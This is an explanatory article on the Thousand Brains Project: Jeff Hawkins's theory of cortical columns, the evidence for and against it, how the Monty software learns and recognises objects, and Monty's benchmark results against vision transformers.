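# The Thousand Brains Project and Jeff Hawkins's case that AI existential risk is overstated

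## Where the project came from and the theory of the brain behind it

The Thousand Brains Project is a small California nonprofit that builds open-source artificial intelligence modelled on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It grew out of Numenta, a company that Jeff Hawkins co-founded in 2005, and the Gates Foundation paid for part of the project's early work. The project's first software system, Monty, is named after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. Monty is based on the Thousand Brains Theory, which Hawkins and his colleagues at Numenta developed. According to this theory, the neocortex consists of many thousands of small, similar units called cortical columns. Each column learns its own models of whole objects as the body moves, and the columns combine their estimates of what the body is sensing.

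In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins also argues that intelligent machines pose little threat to human existence. That argument could be wrong even if his theory of the cortex is correct, because the theory doesn't establish how a machine with a cortex of its own would behave. The project's software could also work well even if the theory is wrong about brains.

### From handheld computers to a theory of prediction

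Quach (2024), in *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*, reports that Hawkins founded Palm in 1992 and later designed the PalmPilot, a small stylus-operated tablet for storing contacts and notes. Hawkins's deeper interest was neuroscience, which Nellis, in *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model*, says showed in the PalmPilot's handwriting recognition. Hawkins co-founded another device company, Handspring, before moving into neuroscience. According to the career summary in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, he founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in 2002 and Numenta in 2005.

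Hawkins's book *On Intelligence* (2004) appeared between the two. It argues that the neocortex is a memory system that predicts its own input. On Hawkins's account, the cortex stores patterns in the order in which they occurred, recalls the one that best fits the present moment, and uses the rest of that pattern as a forecast, whereas a conventional program works out each answer afresh. Someone climbing a familiar staircase notices at once if a step is a centimetre too high, even if they weren't thinking about the height of the steps. For Hawkins, such surprises show that the brain predicts all the time and mostly below awareness, since the step would not be surprising unless the brain had expected a different height.

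Numenta first tried to turn this into an algorithm with Hierarchical Temporal Memory, which the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* episode lists among the ideas that came out of the research. The algorithm began by converting each input into a sparse pattern, in which only about 2 per cent of the model's cells are active. Sparse patterns are very hard to confuse. If 40 of 2,000 cells are active at a time and a detector connects to just 10 of those 40, the chance that an unrelated random pattern contains all 10 is less than 0.02<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>17</sup>. A detector can therefore identify a pattern reliably from a small part of it.

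A memory for sequences sat on top of this. Each model neuron had ordinary inputs that made it fire and many clusters of connections that could only prime it, or make it ready to fire. A cluster primed the neuron when it matched the activity of the previous moment. When the next input arrived, primed neurons fired slightly before their neighbours and suppressed them. The same musical note therefore activated different neurons in different tunes, and the neurons primed at any moment amounted to a prediction of the next note.

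The algorithm did not account for movement. A melody has a fixed order, but the order of sensations on a fingertip depends on where the finger goes. Ten features of an object can be touched once each in more than 3.6 million orders, and people don't learn an object such as a cup by storing them all. To predict what a finger will feel next, a system needs to represent where on the object the finger is and which way it is moving. In a talk at MIT, *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?*, Hawkins (2017) said that sensory regions process both a sensation and its location relative to the object, and that location is the missing half.

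### The theory, by way of a coffee cup

The theory builds on earlier work by Mountcastle, who reported in 1957, from recordings in cats, that neurons stacked vertically in the cortex respond to the same patch of the body. Two decades later he proposed that this vertical unit, the cortical column, carries out the same basic operation everywhere in the neocortex. On this view, a region handles vision, touch or language because of what it connects to, not because it has special machinery. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) puts the width of a column at around 300 to 600 micrometres. If Mountcastle was right, understanding how one column works would explain most of the neocortex.

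Hawkins argues that a column is a complete sensorimotor system, which learns from how its input changes as the sensor moves. Suppose a person reaches into a dark box and touches a coffee cup with one fingertip. The column that serves the fingertip receives a feature, such as a thin curved edge, and a signal about the finger's movement. Cells in layer 4 represent the feature, and cells in the deeper layer 6a represent the fingertip's location in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the cup. When the finger slides down the side, the movement signal updates the location, much as a navigator without landmarks updates a ship's position from its speed and heading. Connections between the two layers link each feature to its location. Cells in layer 3 represent the whole cup, and their activity stays constant as the feature and location change.

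Recognition uses the same links. A thin curved edge could belong to a cup, a bowl or a jar. These objects differ in what lies four centimetres down and to the right, so the next movement rules some of them out, and finding a handle there identifies the cup. In this way, a column can hold a model of the entire cup even though it never receives more than a fingertip's worth of input at a time.

Hawkins, Subutai Ahmad and Yuwei Cui published this model in 2017 with simulations in which small single-column networks learned to recognise hundreds of objects. The programmers supplied the location signal, and they did not explain how a column would compute it. In a 2019 paper, Hawkins and four colleagues at Numenta proposed that every column does this with cells similar to grid cells. Grid cells, which researchers found in 2005 in the entorhinal cortex at the edge of the neocortex, are neurons that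 track an animal's position as it walks through a room. The similar cells in each column would track the position of a sensor on an object.

A toy example shows how few cells such a code needs. Three rings of 7, 8 and 9 cells track position along a straight line, with one cell active in each ring. A step to the right moves the activity in every ring forward by one cell, and a step to the left moves it back. Position 100 corresponds to cells 2, 4 and 1, the remainders when 100 is divided by 7, 8 and 9. The combination repeats only after 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 steps, so 24 cells can distinguish 504 positions. Adding more rings makes the number of combinations enormous, so each new object can start from a random one with little risk that its codes will match another object's.

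One finger has to move to identify the cup, but a whole hand can often identify it in a single grasp. The theory explains this by voting. Suppose the thumb's column narrows the object to a cup, bowl or jar, the index finger's to a cup or kettle, and the palm's to a cup or jar. Long-range connections link the columns' object layers and strengthen during learning whenever columns sense the same object together. Activity supported by the other columns persists and the rest dies out, leaving only "cup". Voting also works between touch and vision. The theory is named for the thousands of partial models that hold knowledge of a cup. Their agreement produces the single cup we experience, and no central place in the brain assembles it.

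Hawkins extends the theory to thought. A reference frame need not describe physical space, and *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) applies the same principle to abstract concepts in society and mathematics. Thinking about a subject would then mean moving through a reference frame and retrieving what is stored at each location. The idea has some experimental support. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues scanned people who were imagining birds whose necks and legs changed in length, and found a grid-like signal for this two-dimensional "bird space". But the birds varied along only two measurable dimensions, and the account of abstract thought, the least developed part of the theory, gives no procedure for finding the dimensions of concepts such as democracy or proof by induction.

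### Parts, wholes and the thalamus

The early papers contained little about two prominent kinds of wiring: the connections that run up and down between cortical regions, and those that pass through the thalamus, the structure deep in the brain through which most sensory input reaches the cortex. The 2025 paper is an attempt to account for both.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the cortex is a heterarchy, an arrangement in which regions are ranked but also work in parallel, without a fixed top. They cite three anatomical findings that fit poorly with the textbook account of vision, in which the first region detects edges, the next ones detect contours and textures, and whole objects appear only near the top. Higher regions also receive input directly from the thalamus. The primary regions for vision, hearing and touch have two-way connections with one another, which would be of little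 use if each represented only edges or tones. And as far as anatomists know, every column has an output to motor centres, including the columns in regions that textbooks call sensory.

They propose that the ranked connections are used to learn objects made of other objects, such as a cup with a logo on it. Two columns at different levels attend to the same spot. The lower one recognises the logo and the upper one the cup. The upward connection delivers the logo's identity as a feature at that location on the cup, and the downward connection links the location on the cup to the corresponding location on the logo. In 2019 the group had suggested that "displacement cells" store the offset between two objects. But a single offset cannot describe a logo that bends halfway along or grows larger towards one end, and people learn such variants in a few glances. In the new version, the columns therefore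 learn the relation one location at a time. Two levels are enough for deep structures because attention can shift from the dog and its head to the head and its eye.

When a reader tilts their head 20 degrees, the letters land on the retina at an angle but do not look tilted. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest a role for the thalamus here, with its cells rotating the input before it reaches the stored models. Each cell would act as a switch, receiving several neighbouring inputs from the retina and passing on the one selected by feedback from the cortex. The researchers cite recordings from 1999 in which some neurons in the monkey's primary visual cortex kept their response to an edge when the experimenters tilted the animal. This fits the proposal, but the recordings came from the cortex, so they cannot show that the rotation takes place in the thalamus.

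Much of the extension is still a sketch. The authors have no detailed mechanism for computing the orientation of a part relative to its whole, and they call their account of relative size a best guess. But they do name experiments that could contradict the theory. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge only when it belongs to an object on a particular side. The theory predicts that such a cell will keep firing when a familiar object turns, even though the edge's angle on the retina has changed. A 2021 experiment by Tom Franken and John Reynolds gives this prediction some support, but it used squares, which look the same after a quarter turn.

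### How much of this neuroscience supports

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins bases his case for a uniform cortex on several observations. The circuits of visual, touch and language regions look remarkably alike under a microscope, although he grants that the proportions of cells vary and that some regions have an extra cell type. The human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which is enough time for evolution to copy an existing circuit many times but probably not to produce many new ones. In blind people, the visual cortex takes on other functions. People can also learn to program computers, a skill for which no dedicated region could have evolved.

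The reuse of visual cortex is probably the strongest of these pieces of evidence, because the same tissue takes on a different job. Together they make a general learning algorithm plausible, and many neuroscientists accept some form of the idea. But they do little to show that the algorithm is the one Hawkins describes, since a uniform sheet of cortex could just as well run one without reference frames or object models in every column.

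Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams questioned whether cortical columns have a function in their 2005 review of fifty years of research, *The cortical column: a structure without a function*. Their best-studied example was a kind of column in visual cortex that some species have and others lack, and that varies widely within a species. Neither difference has a visible effect on how well the animals see. These findings make it risky to infer what columns compute from how they look. The cortex could still contain a repeated circuit, because neighbouring circuits could blend into one another without clear borders.

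The main argument for reference frames in every column is a deduction. People predict what they will feel when a finger moves across a familiar object, and they could not do so without some representation of where the finger is. This is convincing, but it shows only that the brain tracks such locations somewhere, not that each column does. Showing that would take direct evidence, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that there is no conclusive evidence so far. Several laboratories have found grid-like activity in parts of the neocortex. The closest match is a 2025 preprint by Yu and colleagues, who found grid-like signals in the parietal cortex of people learning how coloured circles were arranged within a larger object. Nobody knows which layer those signals come from or how widespread they are. Hawkins and colleagues add that a failure to find grid-like cells would not disprove their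 main conjectures, since the cortex might build its reference frames in some other way. That is fair, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

The claim that low-level regions represent whole objects has somewhat better support. Experimenters have decoded complex objects from activity in early sensory cortex. This is usually explained by higher regions sending the information down, but the project replies that some object-related signals appear too early for that. Other theorists have moved part of the way towards Hawkins's view. In Rajesh Rao's 2024 theory, every cortical area has both a sensory and a motor role, though the hierarchy remains. Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru argued in 2023 that standard models overemphasize hierarchical depth and neglect the parallel signalling between the cortex and the structures beneath it. Neither work endorses the idea that each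 column contains complete models of objects.

Comparative neuroscientists would object most to Hawkins's division of the brain into new and old. The new brain is the neocortex, which he regards as the organ of intelligence, and the old brain is everything else, which he says supplies drives and emotions. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, a 2020 paper by Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen, criticized this kind of layering. Evolution did not add a new organ on top of a finished reptile brain. Birds and reptiles have a related structure, the pallium, and birds do very well without the neocortex's six layers. The researcher Tegan McCaslin found no obvious difference in intelligence between birds and primates with the same number of neurons.

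Thinking also depends on structures outside the neocortex. The basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath it, help to select thoughts as well as movements, and the thalamus constantly exchanges signals with every cortical region. Hawkins's own later work supports the point about the thalamus. In the 2025 paper, the thalamus performs a computation that the columns need in order to use their models. The same paper describes the cortex's connections to the striatum, the main input station of the basal ganglia, as important but beyond its scope.

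Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who accepts much of Hawkins's framework, has proposed repairing it by replacing the division between new and old brain with one between the parts that learn from scratch and the parts that do not. The learning part is useless to the animal at first and improves with experience. It includes the neocortex or pallium, the hippocampus, the amygdala, part of the basal ganglia, and portions of the thalamus and cerebellum, but not the hypothalamus or brainstem. Simple versions of it existed in the earliest vertebrates, so it is not unique to mammals, though it is unusually large and elaborate in humans.

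This version is consistent with the evidence from birds and keeps the idea that matters for AI, which is that one fairly compact learning system produces most of what people call intelligence. It also makes the engineering harder, because anyone copying that system must understand several interlocking structures, not just the cortical column.

### A grant, a code release and a nonprofit

For most of its history the theory was developed at Numenta, which earned its revenue from machine-learning services for businesses. The work received outside funding in May 2024. The Gates Foundation's *Thousand Brains Project* (2024) grant record shows that its global health division committed $2,690,496 over 24 months to develop a scalable AI platform for "accessible and affordable applications" in the health care of low- and middle-income countries "and beyond". Hawkins told Quach that the foundation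 had initiated the contact because it saw limits in current AI and expected systems that learn by sensing and moving to be useful in global health. Quach was unsure that it would work, and wondered whether scientists still know too little about the brain to build the kind of machines Hawkins imagines.

In November 2024 Numenta released the code under the MIT licence, which allows both commercial and academic use. Two months later it turned the project into an independent nonprofit and promised not to enforce its related patents against anyone who takes this approach. Viviane Clay, who had directed the project at Numenta, became executive director, with a team of seven full-time employees. Hawkins became a research adviser and board member of the nonprofit and kept his seat on Numenta's board. The nonprofit later added Harry Saal, Ed Colligan, Tricia Tomlinson and Max Bennett, the author of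 a popular book on the evolution of intelligence, to its board, according to its announcement *New TBP Board Members*.

The Gates grant reached the end of its 24 months in 2026, and the project has not made clear who has paid for the work since. In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Hawkins and colleagues credit the Gates Foundation, a South Korean government programme for international research, Numenta and the project itself, but they give neither amounts nor dates. The companies that build the leading deep-learning models spend more on a single data centre than the project has received in total. The project was still hiring shortly before the grant ran out. Its *2026/04* (2026) review reports a new staff software engineer, 197 merged code contributions and a finished code repository for ultrasound, which is the listed item closest to the foundation's medical purpose. The best available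 figure for the project's current size is weak, because it comes from an undated job-board page. Tech Jobs for Good's *Thousand Brains Project* lists 10 to 24 employees, all working remotely.

The project is still ambitious. Clay and colleagues want a general platform on which other people can build many kinds of machines that sense and move, from drones to smart homes. Their rule is that the design must never exclude anything the neocortex can do. They are content to leave multiplying very large numbers to calculators and predicting protein structures to deep learning.

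The programmers are also willing to depart from biology wherever engineering offers something better. Monty does not simulate the electrical spikes of neurons, and its first version has no grid cells. It models objects as explicit graphs in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates, which the programmers chose because a person can inspect and debug a graph. Monty's successes and failures therefore test the abstract claim that many small modules that learn objects through movement and then vote make a good design for a machine. They provide little evidence about whether layer 6 of the human cortex contains grid cells.

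## How Monty learns and recognises objects

Monty consists of sensor modules that turn raw data into a standard message, learning modules that store or match those messages, and a motor system that moves the sensors. Each learning module corresponds to a cortical column and recognises an object by locating the sensor on one of its models of known objects. The module keeps a long list of guesses about which object the sensor is on, where on the object it is, and how the object is turned. Each movement of the sensor makes some of these guesses less plausible.

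In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) set out Monty's full algorithm and compare it to the particle filter, which robots have long used to work out their position in a building. A particle filter tracks many possible positions and reweights them as sensor readings arrive. They also credit Browatzki and colleagues, who in 2014 used a particle filter to recognise objects in a humanoid robot's hand. That system compared large two-dimensional images of the object, whereas Monty works from small patches of its surface.

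### From a patch of surface to a message

In the published experiments, the sensors are simulated cameras that measure colour and depth. A sensor module receives a 64 × 64 pixel view of a small patch and reduces it to a description of the point at the centre. It calculates which way the surface faces there and in which directions it curves most and least. On the side of a mug, the surface faces outwards, curves most around the mug, and curves least straight up the side. These three directions determine the orientation of the patch.

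The module sends the result in the Cortical Messaging Protocol (CMP) format, which all of Monty's parts use to communicate. Each message has the form (p, S, n), where p is the location of the point, S is the orientation of the patch, and n is an optional set of other features, such as hue or the strength of the curvature. Locations and orientations are in coordinates centred on the body, so messages from different sensors are directly comparable. A touch sensor would need its own sensor module, but its messages would have the same form. A sensor module can also hold back its messages until the features have changed by a set amount, so the learning module doesn't have to process repeated messages from a blank wall, for example.

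To move the sensor, a learning module sends the motor system a goal state, which uses the same format as sensory data and specifies the pose the sensor should take. Only the motor system's final commands use a different format, because they have to suit a particular camera mount or arm.

### Writing a model

Monty's model of a mug is a set of points. Each point i is a triple (x<sub>i</sub>, S<sub>i</sub>, n<sub>i</sub>), made up of a location, a local orientation and the features found there, and the coordinates belong to the mug, not to the body. In the published experiments, the researchers tell Monty which object it is looking at and how the object is rotated. If R is that rotation and the sensor moves by v, the location on the mug changes by

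x ← x + R⁻¹v

The inverse rotation R⁻¹ converts a direction in the room into a direction on the mug. Monty also applies it to the patch's orientation, then stores the triple.

Monty stores a point in one step, without changing the points already stored. It does not use gradient descent, the method that trains deep networks by making many small adjustments to all their weights. Leadholm and colleagues call Monty's method the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. The comparison is loose, since the software just adds an entry to a list. In a forum reply, *How learning in monty works (algorithmically)?*, the Thousand Brains Project team mentions another kind of object model that also takes into account how often each feature has appeared at a location.

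One view of an object leaves most of it hidden, so most of the experiments present each object to Monty in 14 rotations, which correspond to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. An eye-like sensor scans each view in a spiral, while a finger-like one follows the surface. Because Monty has the rotation for each view, it can place all the points in one reference frame. It skips points that nearly duplicate those already stored.

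This supervision makes the task much easier because Monty doesn't have to determine whether two views show the same mug, or how far the mug has turned between them. Without labels, Monty would first try to recognise the object, then extend the matching model, or start a new one if no known object had any positive evidence. A recognition error could merge two objects into one model or split one object between two. The code supports learning without labels, and the project considers it central to the design, but the published experiments did not test it.

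### Matching observations to a model

During recognition, Monty has to infer the object and its rotation. Each hypothesis consists of an object m, a rotation R, a location x on the object, and an evidence score e.

At the start, every stored point on every known object is a possible location. Monty does not try a fixed list of rotations at each one. It calculates the rotation that would make the stored patch line up with the observed patch. If the observed orientation is S and the stored one is S<sub>i</sub>, then S = RS<sub>i</sub>, and so

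R = SS<sub>i</sub>⁻¹

This is why Monty can identify an object at a rotation it wasn't trained on. The calculation usually gives two possible rotations for each point, because a direction of curvature can be read either way. For example, a line running up the side of a mug also runs down it. On a flat surface or a sphere, no direction curves more than any other, so Monty samples several rotations around the direction the surface faces. A model with 1,000 points therefore starts with at least 2,000 hypotheses.

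After each movement, the module updates each hypothesis's location with the same formula as in learning, x ← x + R⁻¹v, but uses that hypothesis's own guess for R. It then compares the new observation with the stored points near that location. *Evidence Based Learning Module*, part of the Thousand Brains Project's documentation, gives the scoring rule. If there is no stored point within the search radius, the hypothesis's score falls by 1. Otherwise, the match in orientation adds between −1 and 1, and the match in features such as colour adds between 0 and 1. Only the best-matching point in the radius counts. The search region is flattened, so it extends further along the surface than away from it.

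Unlike a wrong shape, a wrong colour therefore cannot lower a hypothesis's score. This is meant to let Monty recognise a blue mug after learning a red one. According to the documentation, it works only partly, because hypotheses compete on relative scores. If the blue mug matches the colour of another object in memory, that object gains points that the learned red mug does not.

### A worked example

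In an invented example, Monty has learned a red mug 10 cm tall with a radius of 4 cm. The handle sticks out along the mug's x axis, and the tops of the handle and rim are flat and level with each other. The search radius is half a centimetre.

The first observation is a flat, red patch facing upwards. Since a flat patch has no direction of curvature, the mug could be turned any way about its vertical axis. Two of Monty's hypotheses put the sensor at (4, 0, 10), where the handle meets the rim. In one the mug is unrotated, and in the other it has turned 90° anticlockwise, seen from above. Both match the colour, so both start with a score of 1. The sensor then moves 3 cm along the room's x axis, so v = (3, 0, 0), and finds another flat, red patch facing upwards.

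| | Unrotated mug | Mug rotated by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Movement on the mug, R⁻¹v | (3, 0, 0) | (0, −3, 0) |
| New location | (7, 0, 10) | (4, −3, 10) |
| What the model has there | Flat top of the handle | Nothing: the location is 1 cm outside the rim |
| Change in evidence | +1 for orientation, +1 for colour | −1 |
| Score | 3 | 0 |

If someone had painted the handle blue since training, the unrotated hypothesis would have gained 1 instead of 2 and would still be ahead. But a hypothesis that began half a centimetre further out on the handle also remains possible, and Monty needs more movements to distinguish it from the leading one.

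### When Monty stops

Monty stops when the leading hypothesis's score exceeds every other score by a set margin. In the paper, the margin is a fixed amount, θ. The documentation expresses it as a percentage of the leader's score, so at 20 per cent, a leader with 10 points wins once no other hypothesis has more than 8. A larger margin makes recognition slower but more certain. If no hypothesis has won after a maximum number of steps, for example 500, Monty reports the leader anyway.

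A plain bowl would never meet this condition. Turning it about its vertical axis changes nothing the sensor can detect, so many rotations stay about equally well supported. To handle such cases, Monty tracks all the rotations within θ of the best-supported one. If that set barely changes for five steps in a row, and every hypothesis in it concerns the same object, Monty reports the object and treats the rotations as equivalent. Leadholm and colleagues define symmetric poses as those that an agent cannot tell apart by exploring the object.

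The definition is convenient because nobody has to label the symmetries in advance, but it makes symmetry depend on where the sensor has been. A mug with its handle hidden could look as symmetric as a bowl to a camera that cannot move round it. When the system reports a symmetry, the researchers score whichever of the equivalent rotations is closest to the truth, which would inflate the score of a system that declared symmetry too readily. To guard against this, they kept the five-step setting throughout and checked how closely the models overlapped when turned to the supposedly equivalent poses. The overlap was close, which suggests that most of the symmetries were real.

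### Choosing where to move

The experiments use two kinds of agent, the project's term for a set of sensors that move together. The distant agent pivots on a fixed point, like an eye. The surface agent stays close to the object and moves along it like a fingertip, but it can also sense colour.

The two agents' basic movements require no knowledge of objects. During recognition, the distant agent moves randomly over the visible surface and reverses its last move if a sudden change in depth indicates it has moved off the edge. The surface agent follows pronounced curves, such as the rim or handle of a mug, as people tend to do when they identify something by touch.

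The hypothesis-testing policy makes use of what Monty has learned. Suppose the leading hypothesis is a mug and the runner-up is a soup can. The learning module rotates both models as their hypotheses require and overlays them so that the sensor's supposed location on each coincides. For every point on the mug, it measures the distance to the nearest point on the can, and it picks the point where this distance is greatest. With a<sub>i</sub> for the points of the leading model and b<sub>j</sub> for those of its rival, the target is

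i\* = argmax<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> ‖a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>‖

That point is on the handle, and the module sends the motor system a goal state that would bring it into view. If the sensor finds a handle there, that is evidence against the can. The same method can distinguish between two poses of one object, such as a mug with its handle to the left or to the right.

The formula compares only locations, so it cannot help distinguish two cans of the same size with different labels. It also searches only the leading model. If the can were the leading model, no point on it would correspond to the mug's handle, and the policy might instead choose the middle of the lid, where the mug has an opening.

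The programmers wrote this policy by hand, and Monty can apply it to a new object once it has a model of that object, without training by reward. The policy relies on a shortcut in the simulator, where the sensor jumps straight to the target, whereas a real arm would have to find a path around the mug. When several learning modules propose goals, the motor system follows the goal with the highest confidence. This confidence is the score of the proposing module's leading hypothesis divided by the number of observations the module has received.

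### Voting

Learning modules vote by sharing their hypotheses, as columns do in the theory. They cannot simply pass on their estimated locations, because their sensors are on different parts of the object. The sender therefore shifts each hypothesis by the distance between the two sensors. If d is the displacement from the sender's sensor to the receiver's, the location in the vote is

x̂ = x + R⁻¹d

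This is the same formula as for movement, except that it uses the displacement between two sensors instead of the displacement of one sensor as it moves. In the mug example, the first sensor would not need to move if there were a second sensor 3 cm further along the x axis. The unrotated hypothesis becomes a vote for (7, 0, 10), which is on the handle, and the rotated hypothesis becomes a vote for (4, −3, 10), which is in empty space. The second module's hypotheses about the handle are close to the vote for (7, 0, 10) and gain evidence from it, but the module has no hypotheses near (4, −3, 10).

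When two modules have each sensed part of a mug, they strengthen each other's mug hypotheses only if those hypotheses also agree on the mug's location and orientation. The sensors can move relative to each other, and could be on two different hands, because Monty recalculates d at each step.

Before sending its votes, a module rescales its evidence to a range of −1 to 1, so that a module that has been gathering evidence for a long time doesn't outweigh one that has just started. It can also send only its strongest hypotheses, which saves a lot of computation. The receiving module averages the votes near each of its own hypotheses, giving closer votes more weight, and adds the result to that hypothesis's score. Recognition ends when a set number of modules have each found a match.

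Modules vote at every step, and each vote draws on all the evidence the sender has accumulated, including earlier votes from the receiver. The same observation can therefore count more than once, so the scores should not be treated as probabilities. The method also assumes that the modules learned the object at the same time and so share a reference frame. The content of a vote does not depend on the type of sensor, and the Thousand Brains Project says that voting works between different senses, but Leadholm and colleagues left demonstrating this to future work.

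### Objects made of parts

A learning module's output is also a CMP message, with the object's identity as a feature and its estimated pose as the pose, so a second module can take input from the first just as it would from a sensor. In Clay and colleagues' example, one module recognises a tyre, and the module above it stores "tyre" as a feature at a certain location in its model of a car. The upper module uses the same algorithm to learn features at poses, but each feature is an entire object.

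In the forum discussion *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* (2025), the Thousand Brains Project team explains that several levels learn the same object at different resolutions. The levels are not meant to divide the work strictly between parts and wholes. The lowest level might learn a stapler as one undivided shape, even if a higher level represents it as an arrangement of parts.

Stacking is the least tested part of the design described here. The 2025 experiments did not include stacking, moving objects, or actions that change the world. That September, the team was still discussing how to measure success. In a recorded meeting, the Thousand Brains Project's *Modeling and Evaluating Compositional Object Representations* (2025), the team considered Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and a dataset of its own.

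### Departures from biology and changes since 2025

The programmers use point models for convenience and do not claim that the brain does the same. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Learning Module* documentation, as of May 2026, the team may later replace these models with something closer to Numenta's Hierarchical Temporal Memory, combined with mechanisms like grid cells. The other parts of Monty would not have to change, because they receive only a module's messages. Monty also sets aside new memory for each object it learns, whereas a cortical column must use the neurons it already has.

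Monty's two earlier types of learning module permanently rejected a hypothesis after one observation that didn't fit, so a single noisy reading could eliminate the right answer. The evidence-based module, which is still the default, fixed this by giving each hypothesis an evidence score. But it cannot recognise an object at a different size, which one of the older types could do by comparing the lengths of movements.

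The biggest change since the 2025 paper is in how Monty handles its list of hypotheses. In the paper's version, Monty builds the whole list from the first observation and keeps it until the end of the episode. Noise in that observation therefore causes errors in every hypothesis. The list is also useless once the sensor moves to a different object, and unlikely hypotheses keep taking up memory. The Thousand Brains Project's *Dynamic Adjustment of Hypothesis Space Size* describes a prototype that deletes hypotheses whose evidence is not growing fast enough and samples new ones from recent observations. The team found that it made recognition faster and more accurate.

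In December 2025, the Thousand Brains Project's video *Looking Inside Monty's "Brain"* (2025) showed Monty pruning its hypotheses and adding new ones through what the team calls burst sampling. In May 2026, one page of the documentation still described the feature as planned. Monty generates new hypotheses only from the sensor data and the stored points. The project's *Sample Offspring Hypotheses* suggests also sampling close to the leading hypotheses, as particle filters do, so that Monty could refine a nearly correct pose.

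Because scores have no upper limit, an old hypothesis has a head start over a better-fitting one added partway through. Capping the scores would remove this advantage but also make old evidence fade. As the Thousand Brains Project's *Improve Bounded Evidence Performance* points out, Monty could then lose the benefit of having found a mug's handle earlier in a long sequence. The team's most promising idea is to have the sensor keep returning to the features that matter most, but they still list the problem as open.

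## What Monty has achieved, and Hawkins's case against deep learning

Monty's main published results are on one task, identifying a household object and its orientation. Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on the 77 objects of the YCB set, a standard collection in robotics that includes mugs, cutlery and food packaging. Each object appeared alone in the Habitat simulator. Random guessing would identify the right object 1.3 per cent of the time.

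### Results on 77 household objects

Monty named 98.6 per cent of the objects correctly when they appeared at rotations it had learned. The researchers then made the task harder.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Learned rotations, with noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, with noise | 88.1% | 6° |
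| New rotations, with noise and uniform colour | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise consisted of random errors in the sensor readings, typically about 2 mm in location and 2° in surface orientation. In the last condition, every surface was the same intense blue. Monty had not encountered the noise or the color change in training.

New rotations alone lowered Monty's accuracy by less than six percentage points, which fits a design that calculates an object's rotation instead of choosing from remembered ones. Removing colour differences lowered it by another 15 points, so Monty relies mainly on shape but also uses colour. Some of the objects are boxes and cans that people would also confuse without their labels. The rotation errors cover only the objects that Monty identified correctly, and because they are medians, they give little information about its worst mistakes.

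The way the sensor moves also affects the results. A finger-like agent that followed curved edges did better than a camera that pivoted at random, probably because the camera could not see the back of the object. The researchers then added the hypothesis-testing policy, which sends the sensor to a place where the two leading candidates differ. Accuracy rose from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent, and the median number of steps fell from 30 to 28. With 77 objects at five rotations each, that is 371 correct answers instead of 368, which is weak evidence for the policy. Leadholm and colleagues expect it to matter more on harder tasks.

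Adding learning modules that voted with one another had a larger effect. Monty needed far fewer steps, and its accuracy stayed about the same. But each trial ended as soon as any two modules reached an answer, however many modules there were. Even without voting, the fastest two of eight modules would tend to finish sooner than both modules in a two-module system. Leadholm and colleagues report no control in which the modules worked separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from voting.

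### The comparison with vision transformers

The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, deep networks that divide an image into small squares and learn how the squares relate to one another. One transformer had already learned from 14 million photographs, and the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the household objects. They trained another from scratch. Both received colour and depth images of the objects at the same rotations that Monty had learned from. To keep the comparison even, the researchers did not let Monty move its camera around the objects or use its hypothesis-testing policy.

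After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50 per cent of the objects at new rotations, compared with about 30 per cent for the transformer trained from scratch. After eight views, Monty reached 88 per cent. The pretrained transformer classified objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at estimating their rotation. Monty's rotation estimates still had a mean error of 46° after eight views, compared with about 126° for random guesses.

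When Monty learned the 77 objects one after another, its accuracy on all the objects learned so far declined only slightly. The pretrained transformer forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones, a common problem in neural networks called catastrophic forgetting.

Leadholm and colleagues estimate that training the pretrained transformer took about 528 million times as many arithmetic operations as training Monty. Almost all of the transformer's operations were for general pretraining, which involved 90 passes through 14 million images, or 1.26 billion image presentations. Fine-tuning took 25 passes through 1,078 images, or about 27,000 presentations. By the same method of estimation, fine-tuning alone needed about 11,000 times as many operations as training Monty.

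The paper misprints the ratio for the transformer trained from scratch as "34,0000×", which should be about 34,000×. That network made 75 passes through the 1,078 images, about 1/15,600 of the pretraining, and 528 million divided by 15,600 is roughly 34,000.

The smaller ratios are better measures of the computation needed to learn these objects. Pretraining happens once, and people can then adapt the same network to many other tasks. Counting all of that computation toward 77 household objects makes Monty look far more efficient than dividing it among those tasks would. Even so, a factor of 11,000 is large, and it reflects a real advantage of Monty's one-step learning. It does not translate directly into energy or time, because graphics chips perform a transformer's multiplications very efficiently and are less suited to Monty's searches through stored points.

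Other choices made the test harder for the transformers. Engineers usually supplement a small set of images with altered copies, a technique called data augmentation. For example, they could rotate an image in its own plane and calculate the object's new rotation. The researchers left this out so that both systems would learn from the same data. That choice is reasonable for measuring how much each system learns from a fixed set of views, but it understates what a transformer could do in practice.

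The rotation scores may favour Monty too. Leadholm and colleagues make an allowance for symmetrical objects with Monty, but describe no such allowance for the transformers, which give only one rotation each. They also did not compare Monty with PoseCNN or DenseFusion, two deep-learning systems that other researchers had designed to estimate object poses and tested on part of the YCB set.

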